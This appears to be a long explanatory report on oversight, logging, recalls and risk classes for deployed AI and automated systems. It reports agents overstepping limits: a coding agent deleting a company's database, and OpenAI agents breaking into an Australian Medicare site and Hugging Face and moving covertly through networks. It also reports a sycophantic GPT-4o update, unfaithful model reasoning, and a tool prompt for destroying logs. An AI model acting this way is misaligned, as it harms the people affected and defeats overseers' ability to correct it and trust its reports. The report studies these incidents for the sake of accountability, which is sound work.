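In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%. The systems made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night, because reacting quickly doesn't help if the sensors miss the person.

Fast action can also be wrong. In 2022 American regulators opened an investigation into Tesla after 354 complaints that its cars had braked for no apparent reason, which can cause a rear-end crash. Emergency braking works well overall because the action is simple and rarely needed, and an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a collision. Deleting a database has none of these advantages, and it can almost always wait a minute for a person to check it.

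### Delays, limits, cut-outs and approvals

People can make oversight useful either by stopping a system sooner or by delaying the harm. Four common remedies do this in different ways.

| Remedy | How it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before an action takes effect | Gives people time to notice and cancel | Urgent actions, such as braking |
| Limit on rate or size | Caps the damage before anyone notices | A single small action that does great harm |
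| Automatic cut-out | Removes human reaction time | Faults it doesn't measure, or machines with no safe state |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Puts the check before the harm | People who approve out of habit |

Delays do little harm when nothing is urgent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed the command the agent had used so that deletions take effect only after a waiting period. The agent could make the same mistake again, but its owner could undo it.

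Limits and cut-outs suit systems that have to work quickly, and exchanges combine the two. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* explains that its American stock-index futures can't move more than 7% overnight, and a move of more than 3.5% within an hour pauses trading for two minutes. Someone has to choose these numbers in advance. If a limit is too tight, it interrupts normal business and people look for ways around it, while a loose one allows a lot of damage before it takes effect. A limit on the number of deletions would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent sent only one command.

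Approval is the best protection against that kind of command, as long as the agent can't skip it. Yue's instruction to wait was part of the conversation, so it disappeared when the software condensed the record. A mail server that refused to delete anything without her confirmation would still have made the agent wait. But people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but someone who clicks "yes" all day can easily miss a harmful one. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions keeps the requests rare enough for people to read.

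## Does a record of what a system did reduce the harm it does?

A record of what a system did reduces harm only if someone reads it and acts on it. Even then, it usually prevents a later accident rather than the one it describes, because a log shows a deletion or a collision only after it has happened.

Full traceability also means knowing why a system acted, which version of it acted, and on whose behalf. The last of these is the easiest to overlook. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on accountability when AI agents write software, cites a design principle from the American standards agency NIST that people must be able to trace security-relevant actions "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". An AI agent may use one employee's login for a task that came from another agent, so a server's log can show the name of someone who wasn't involved.

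### What a record has to contain

The PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, gives an idea of what investigators need.

| What to record | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The task, and the login problem that interrupted it |
| Outputs | What the agent wrote to its user |
| Actions | One delete command, its time and the host's reply |
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.6, and the version of the software around it |
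| Configuration | The agent's instructions, tools and settings |
| Identity | Which agent sent the command, and for which user |
| Authority | An access key from an unrelated file, and what the key allowed |

Without the last row, an investigator would see a valid command sent with a valid key and might conclude that somebody had meant to delete the data. The record also has to be made as the system runs, because a language model given the same input again may act differently. A robot's record needs sensor readings and motor commands timestamped by a single clock, so that investigators can tell whether it braked before or after it detected a person.

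Joshua Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that investigators need to know how people built a system and for what purpose, as well as what it did. Knight Capital's trading records, for example, would show the unwanted trades but not the untested code change from seven years earlier that helped cause them.

### How a record can reduce harm

If a fault keeps recurring, the harm depends largely on how long it takes people to correct it:

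> total harm = harm from the first event + harm per day × days until the fault is corrected

Suppose a fault in a fleet of delivery robots causes an injury that costs $50,000 and then $2,000 a day in smaller losses. The figures are invented.

| | Without a useful record | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Days to discover the fault | 30 | 10 |
| Days to find its cause | 20 | 2 |
| Days to correct it | 5 | 5 |
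| Later losses | $110,000 | $34,000 |
| First injury | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $160,000 | $84,000 |

The record nearly halves the total harm, but the first injury is just as severe. If a fault does all its damage at once, there is no later harm to reduce. If someone watches the record live, it can help sooner, because that person can stop a task partway through.

Records also help injured people get compensation. After an accident with a care robot, a log could show which of the companies involved was at fault. Compensation moves the cost away from the victim, though it doesn't undo the injury. A company that expects to pay, or expects investigators to read its logs, has a reason to be more careful.

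### Recorders in cars and robots

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves the car's speed, braking and other readings from the last few seconds before a crash. In 2024 American regulators decided to extend the recording from 5 seconds to 20, because the shorter one often missed when the driver started trying to avoid the crash. These recorders were designed for human drivers, so they don't necessarily show whether a person or a computer was driving.

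UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on a motorway, requires a recorder that logs each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency maneuver or detects a collision. It also records the time of each event and the software version. If a car asked the driver to take over two seconds before a crash, the log would help show that the driver had too little warning. It would not show why the car detected the obstacle so late, because the regulation doesn't require the recorder to store camera footage.

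In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder for robots, based on aircraft flight recorders, that would continuously save what a robot sensed, what it decided and how it moved. Winfield and colleagues published a draft open standard for it in 2022. Household robots still have no equivalent of aviation's independent investigators, who read the flight recorders and publish what they find.

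### Identifiers, logs and live monitoring for AI agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, assesses three measures for software agents. An agent identifier lets a website or another company know that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. An activity log records what the agent did, and real-time monitoring checks for problems while the agent is working. Versions of these measures that collect more information intrude further on users' privacy. Chan and colleagues also discuss the power that such records could give to the few companies holding them.

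*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to automatically record everything they do, which is an advantage over human employees. But it adds that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring to be effective.

The records can also be hard to link. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, defines "agent untraceability" as the inability to determine the events, identities and authorizations behind an agent's actions. Agents often use the permissions of whoever gave them the task. One task can therefore leave entries in several companies' logs under different names, with no shared reference number to connect them. In one of OWASP's hypothetical attacks, someone uses a former contractor's login to insert a back door into a company's code, and the logs contain only generic bot names.

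Investigators can often reconstruct something from partial records, so OWASP goes too far when it says that responding to an incident becomes "impossible" in these conditions. OWASP ranks untraceability ninth out of ten risks, based on experts' view of their severity, which seems about right for a weakness that rarely hurts anyone by itself.

Outsiders know little about how well developers handle any of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Most of the agents do not identify themselves as AI by default to the people and websites they interact with. A developer that publishes nothing could still keep excellent logs, but its customers would have to trust that it does.

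### The Cruise crash

In a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a Cruise car stopped and then dragged a pedestrian roughly 20 feet. Cruise had a detailed record of the crash, including the dragging, and its staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw footage only up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency.

Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired to review the company's conduct later found that staff had intended to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted some of the meetings. The staff had not pointed out the dragging, and had relied on the video to show it.

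Cruise's cars kept running for three weeks with software that could make the same mistake, until the department suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise later paid $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports to the federal road-safety regulator, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. Those payments were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company, so losing the permits was probably the stronger deterrent.

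Cruise's footage did not help the injured woman at the time, but it gave regulators grounds to take the cars off the road. Regulators got those grounds late because Cruise held the only full copy and controlled how people saw it. A rule requiring Cruise to send the complete recording to a regulator automatically would have removed that control.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare site and entered it between about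 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach in its records | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | About 30 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness in its server | 4 days |

The first two figures come from Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026). OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security problems, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

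Without OpenAI's records, the Australian government might never have learned about the breach or the weakness. That weakness let anyone with the right technique run instructions on the server without a password, and it was still there in September. An attacker with worse intentions could have used it at any point in those three months.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted data. The government has also found no evidence of access to patient records, and Stone notes that the statistics site was separate from the systems that hold them. How reassuring these findings are depends on how complete the logs are.

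OpenAI chose to delay telling the Australian government about the breach. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company said it wanted time to investigate and give a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for its response as well as for the breach.

The 54 days before that are harder to shorten. OpenAI had stored the evidence of the breach all along, but nobody looked for it until after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. OpenAI then went back over billions of agent runs and found the breach. Kitson (2026) puts the material under review at 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and the cost at more than $500,000 a day in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. By early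 October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Later that month it disclosed two more incidents that it rated "critical", which had also gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

An identifier might have helped, because if the site's logs had marked the requests as coming from an OpenAI agent, Services Australia could have asked the company about them in June. But an agent that is breaking into a server can't be relied on to identify itself, so OpenAI's network would have to attach the identifier where the agent couldn't remove it.

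OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. This is plausible, but an alert helps only if staff respond well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, eight days after the Medicare breach. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI staff therefore had a relevant warning before the Medicare breach and another before the attack on Hugging Face.

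In July 2026, while the government still knew nothing about the breach, ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published advice for organizations that use AI agents. It recommended logs, live monitoring, alerts for unauthorized behavior and a way to halt the agent. Being able to halt the agent matters most for limiting harm from an event already under way. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an internal process that OpenAI has since introduced for staff to raise safety issues.

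### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to log events automatically. The developer and the organization using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For face recognition and similar remote identification, the log must show when each search began and ended, the database used, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

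Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread incident or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, a developer may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

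A 15-day reporting limit would have halved the time OpenAI took to tell Australia, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the limit applies only once a developer becomes aware of an incident. Six months of logs would have been enough in that case, but not for slow harms such as the English-test scandal in Britain, where the software wrongly flagged people for three years.

### Logs that nobody reads, and logs that are wrong

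Large systems produce more records than people can read. If a detector wrongly flagged one agent run in a million, two billion runs would produce 2,000 false alarms. Even far fewer warnings can go unread, as Knight Capital's did. Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more real problems.

A model's account of its reasons can mislead investigators. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answers to test questions. When a model changed its answer to match a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are old, and the test used one kind of influence, so the figures may not apply to current agents. Still, investigators should treat written reasoning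 as a clue and rely on the log of actions to establish what happened.

An agent with enough access can also change the log of its actions. OWASP describes a malicious tool used to instruct an agent to "clean temporary debug logs", so that destroying the evidence looks like maintenance. Attackers can also add false entries or tamper with the charts meant to explain a model's decision.

One defense against tampering is to give each log entry a short code calculated from its contents and the code of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its code changes, and so does every code after it. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the owner has to keep copies of recent codes on a separate machine. This method reveals changes to the log but not actions the system never logged, so it is safer for the mail server or database to record an agent's commands than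 for the agent to do it.

Detailed records can threaten privacy even when they are accurate. A home robot's log could contain months of video of a family, and an agent's log could contain its user's medical questions and passwords. Such material can leak. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Car recorders keep readings only from the seconds around an accident. Doing the same with a robot's video would protect the family better, but it would miss faults that build up slowly.

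### Do recorders measurably reduce harm?

No published study appears to compare the harm done by similar AI systems with and without good records. The nearest evidence comes from studies of recording people.

*Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) compared 840 company vehicles in Belgium and the Netherlands, 270 of which had a recorder. Accidents fell by about 20% in the fleets that used recorders. In Washington, D.C., Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers and found no detectable difference in the use of force or in complaints.

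A study of commercial drivers by Jennifer Bell and colleagues (2017) may help explain why results differ. Every vehicle had a system that recorded risky driving. Some drivers got no feedback, some saw a warning light, and others got the light plus coaching from a supervisor who reviewed the videos with them. Only the coached group improved significantly more than the drivers without feedback. The comparison separates the effect of recording drivers from the effect of using the recordings to coach them, though the study measured risky driving rather than injuries.

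These results apply only partly to AI. A driver may take more care simply because a recorder is running, but an AI system has no job to lose, so any deterrent has to work through the company that builds or runs it. But engineers can use a log to correct every copy of a model at once.

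## Can a deployed system be repaired or withdrawn in time?

A company that controls every copy of a system can restrict or withdraw it within hours or days, but a repair that works can take months. Until the system is repaired or withdrawn, a recurring fault does more harm each day.

Suppose 3,000 vehicles share a fault that causes one harmful event per 100,000 vehicle-days. The fleet averages 0.03 events a day, so the expected total is 0.06 events if engineers repair the fault in two days and 1.8 if they take sixty. The chance of at least one event rises from about 6% to 83%.

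A quick partial measure can prevent more harm than a slow complete one. If the company takes a day to react and then keeps its vehicles off the roads where 90% of the events happen, about 0.2 events happen over the sixty days instead of 1.8.

### Ways to correct a system

| Correction | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The developer restores an earlier version | The earlier version may have faults of its own |
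| Remote update | The developer sends new software to every copy | The fix may not work, and copies that are offline miss it |
| Physical repair | A technician replaces or adjusts a part | It is slow, and some owners never bring the machine in |
| Restriction of use | The system stops doing the risky task | Users lose that service |
| Recall | The manufacturer formally declares a defect and offers a remedy | It works only as well as the remedy |

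A recall is a legal process, and its remedy can be any of the other four corrections. In many recalls of self-driving cars, the cars don't go to a garage.

Developers can also restrict the use of an AI model without shutting it down. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists limits on particular users, on how often people can use the model, and on certain features or purposes.

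### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Restoring an earlier version is often the fastest repair because that version already exists and engineers know how it behaves. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the update made it agree with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring an earlier version on April 28. On April 29, Sam Altman said that all free users had the earlier version again and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

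The faulty version of ChatGPT was in service for about four days. According to Neowin, ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, so even four days exposed many people to it. Rolling back a chatbot also can't undo decisions people have already made on its advice.

Restoring the old version gave OpenAI time for a slower repair. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was changing how it uses feedback, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

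### Waymo's recalls

Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it can update every one without contacting customers. Few manufacturers of physical machines are better placed to make repairs, yet some of Waymo's repairs have taken months or failed.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo reported a fault in how its cars handled this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In mid-September 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behavior of others on the road. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

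The first known case happened on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee approved a fix on October 30. All 3,067 Waymo cars had the fix by November 17, which was 56 days after the first known case but only 18 days after the approval. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo's software fix may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents the agency had counted came after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). But that could be true even if the fix made incidents much rarer, because the fault had existed for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA has had almost a year since then to collect cases. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo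 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo could have reduced the risk by restricting its cars while it checked the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Texas authorities had asked the company to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it believed its software changes were sufficient. Two more school bus incidents occurred in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining them.

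Waymo acted faster when one of its cars came to a flooded road. On April 20, 2026, an empty car detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on May 6, shows that the company was still developing a permanent repair.

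Closed freeway lanes have been the hardest problem. The events up to June in this timeline come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and most of the later ones come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11–19 | Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and Waymo then restricted freeway driving |
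| May 18–19 | Seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| June 16–29 | Waymo updated all 3,871 affected cars, and resumed freeway driving on June 25 |
| October 1–November 9 | Eleven more incidents took place in closed lanes |
| November 11 | California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo soon halted freeway rides nationwide |
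| November 30 | Waymo still had no fix for its 4,488 cars |

Waymo's restrictions worked immediately because cars kept off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes. Repairing the software was harder because some cars had failed to recognize a construction zone, while others had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo also had to judge when it was safe to lift each restriction, and both times it lifted one, cars entered closed lanes again.

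On the same day as its latest freeway recall, Waymo filed another over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision, and that Waymo had finished the update on November 6, about two weeks before filing. A recall date therefore doesn't reliably show when a danger began or ended.

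### Drift

A system can also get worse without anyone changing it. This decline in performance, called drift, happens because the world no longer matches the data the model learned from.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) measured drift in a program that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. The program ranks more than 5 million veterans by risk. Among the 10% ranked highest, the share who died or were hospitalized fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, which meant about 18,288 more false alarms. There was no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, so the decline seems to have come with the COVID-19 pandemic.

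In both years, the 10% of veterans the program ranked as highest risk included about 48% of those who went on to die or enter hospital, so it had not become noticeably worse at finding sick people. But the share of all veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the program still flagged one in ten, more of its warnings were wrong. In a case like this, flagging fewer people might help as much as retraining the model.

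Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four other hospital systems and found that none kept the performance it had shown in tests before deployment. Missing or late data gave an early warning, while patients' outcomes took longer to reach the records. The study excluded systems that engineers had retrained or adjusted, so its results apply to systems without such maintenance.

Drift isn't inevitable, even in a pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports no sign of drift over a year in a tool that predicts blood culture results. When drift does occur, retraining can reverse it. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, reports that retraining a model whenever a monitor detected drift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

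### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked the recall records of 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. When the study ended, 59% were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. A manufacturer may correct a device well before the FDA closes the case, so an open recall doesn't necessarily mean that patients are still in danger.

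Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices often come late. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the median recall came 458 days after the FDA authorized the device. If the fault was there from the start, half of the recalled devices had been on the market with it for at least 15 months.

Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Physical parts can break, which probably explains some of the difference. Software companies may also fix faults through ordinary updates that they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these updates are missing from their data.

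Software is still the main known cause of recalls among AI devices. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) traces 46% of 162 recalls to software, compared with 9% of recalls of other devices that the FDA cleared in the same way. Better testing might prevent some recalls. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

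### Copies that nobody can correct

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, can't correct the copies that other people download. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded it and put their own copies online. Microsoft could not have made anyone switch to a better version. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) recommend that developers of the most advanced models keep control over access to them.

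If a company keeps control of a deployed system, the system may stop working when the company closes. Moxie was a $799 robot that talked with children to help them practice social skills, and its conversations depended on online services that its maker, Embodied, paid for. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was shutting down after an investment fell through and that the robots would stop working. Parents had to explain this to their children. Embodied later released software that let owners run the robot from a home computer. This kept some robots working, but left no company responsible for correcting a robot that said something dangerous to a child.

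Losing a maker's support can be worse when the device is a medical implant. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, when more than 350 blind people had received one. Those who still relied on the implant could lose their artificial vision if a part failed. The implants were not advanced AI, but an implanted AI device would depend on its maker in the same way.

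### Withdrawals that hurt users

Withdrawing a system can harm people who depend on it. In February 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Some users had come to see their chatbot as a partner, and they were so upset that moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

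These cases became known through complaints, so nobody can tell how many users suffered lasting harm. The number at risk could be large; judging by OpenAI's figures, more than a million people may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. A company can give users notice and time to adjust, but a faulty system then stays in service longer.

### When an update breaks every copy

A company that can repair every copy of a system at once can also break them all with one faulty update. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. The failure didn't involve an AI system, but companies update robots and cars through similar channels.

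CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't run long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, which took days.

The usual precaution is to send an update to a few copies first, and CrowdStrike now does this with such files. If only 1% of the affected computers had received the file before someone noticed the problem, about 85,000 would have crashed.

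Gradual release delays urgent repairs. Waymo spread its school-bus fix over 12 days. If the 3,000 vehicles in the earlier example received a repair evenly over 12 days, the average vehicle would wait six days, which would add 0.18 expected events. That delay is usually worth accepting because a bad update could cause far more events, and Waymo's school-bus fault itself began with an update.

Attackers can use update channels too. In 2020 hackers hid a back door in an update from the American software company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The update had a valid digital signature because the hackers had added their code before the company signed it. A signature can therefore confirm where an update came from, but not that it is safe.

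### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to deal with security weaknesses for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The main duties apply from December 11, 2027. They will cover household robots and talking toys, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules.

The Act is about security, so it would not require a manufacturer to repair a robot that runs a bath too hot. A company that is closing must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. But no other company has to take over its duties, so Moxie's owners would have been little better off.

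In the United States, safety rules can delay repairs to medical devices, because a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change. Since late 2022 the law has let manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, its possible risks and how the manufacturer will test it. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

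For example, the manufacturer of a program that reads X-rays could get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as its accuracy stays above an agreed level. This works well for gradual drift that the manufacturer can foresee, but less well in an event like the pandemic, when the plan may not include the necessary change.

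## How do safety engineers turn these features into a risk class?

Safety engineers rate a few features of a deployment separately, such as how badly it could hurt someone and whether a person could step in, then look up the combination in a table. The resulting class determines how much care and proof the system needs. It doesn't predict how often the system will fail.

The methods for road vehicles, military systems and drones all predate the current wave of AI or grew out of work that did. Together they already score a physical body, movement, speed and human control.

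### Road vehicles: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, uses three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures whether the driver or other people nearby could avoid the harm by reacting in time. C3 means they probably couldn't.

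The three ratings match the three parts of harm potential. Like harm potential, they leave out how often the fault occurs, because engineers use the class to determine how hard they must work to prevent it.

The classes, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, run from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The standard uses a large table to assign the class, but adding up the three numbers gives the same answer, as long as none of them is zero.

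| Severity + exposure + controllability | Class |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | Quality management only |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D |

A study for NHTSA applied the method to automated lane centering, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. Suppose the system fails to steer enough on a fast divided highway, and the car leaves the road and hits something solid. The severity is S3, and the exposure is E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions. If the driver isn't paying attention, controllability is C3, and the ratings add up to 10, which gives class D. With an attentive driver who could easily correct the steering, controllability drops to C1 and the class to B.

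The researchers rated five hazards in a range of driving situations and kept the worst class for each. When the car's design kept the driver engaged, the classes ranged from B to D. When the driver might not be engaged, or the car drove itself, all five hazards were class D.

The controllability rating is based on the assumption that someone can intervene. The researchers found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability for cars that need no driver, some of which have no steering wheel, so they gave all of them C3. This is cautious, but the rating no longer distinguishes one driverless car from another. A car with a backup system that can steer it to the roadside has less potential for harm than a car without one, but both get C3.

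Class D means that the steering has to be reliable enough to work without a driver as a backup. It doesn't mean that a driverless car is more dangerous than an ordinary one. Waymo's cars, for example, seem to crash less than human drivers do on city streets.

### Military systems: how much control the software has

The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, normally combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, engineers instead combine severity with the software's degree of control over the hardware, because the probability that a software function will fail "cannot be based on historical data".

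The standard has four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. The standard also counts environmental damage. The numbers in this table are the software's criticality index, and 1 is the most demanding.

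| Software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: a person or another system must complete the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
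| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For index 1, engineers must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. For index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and for index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor tests. If a program skips the index 1 work, its manager must either pay for it or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk.

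An error by a vision model in a military truck could cause a fatal collision. If the model steers the truck and nothing can stop the truck in time, the model's index is 1. Adding a separate radar system that can brake in time makes the model semi-autonomous, but its index is still 1. If a driver has to confirm each turn and the truck has independent backups, the index is 2. If the model only gives a planner background information for choosing tomorrow's route, the index is 3.

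The categories depend on how much time the operator has to act, as well as how much authority the software has. Software that only displays a warning still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator must act on it immediately to prevent an accident.

It is easier to classify a system as redundant than to keep it redundant in use. If the driver starts approving every turn out of habit, the truck's official index stays at 2 even though the model is steering almost alone.

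### Drones: the ground risk class

*Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), published by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, sets out a method for rating the risk of a planned drone operation. The same drone can therefore get a low rating over a desert and a high one over a city. The method's target is less than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground.

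The first rating is the intrinsic ground risk class. It depends on the drone's size, its maximum speed and the number of people below.

| People per km² | 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s | 20 m, 120 m/s | 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no outsiders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
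| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

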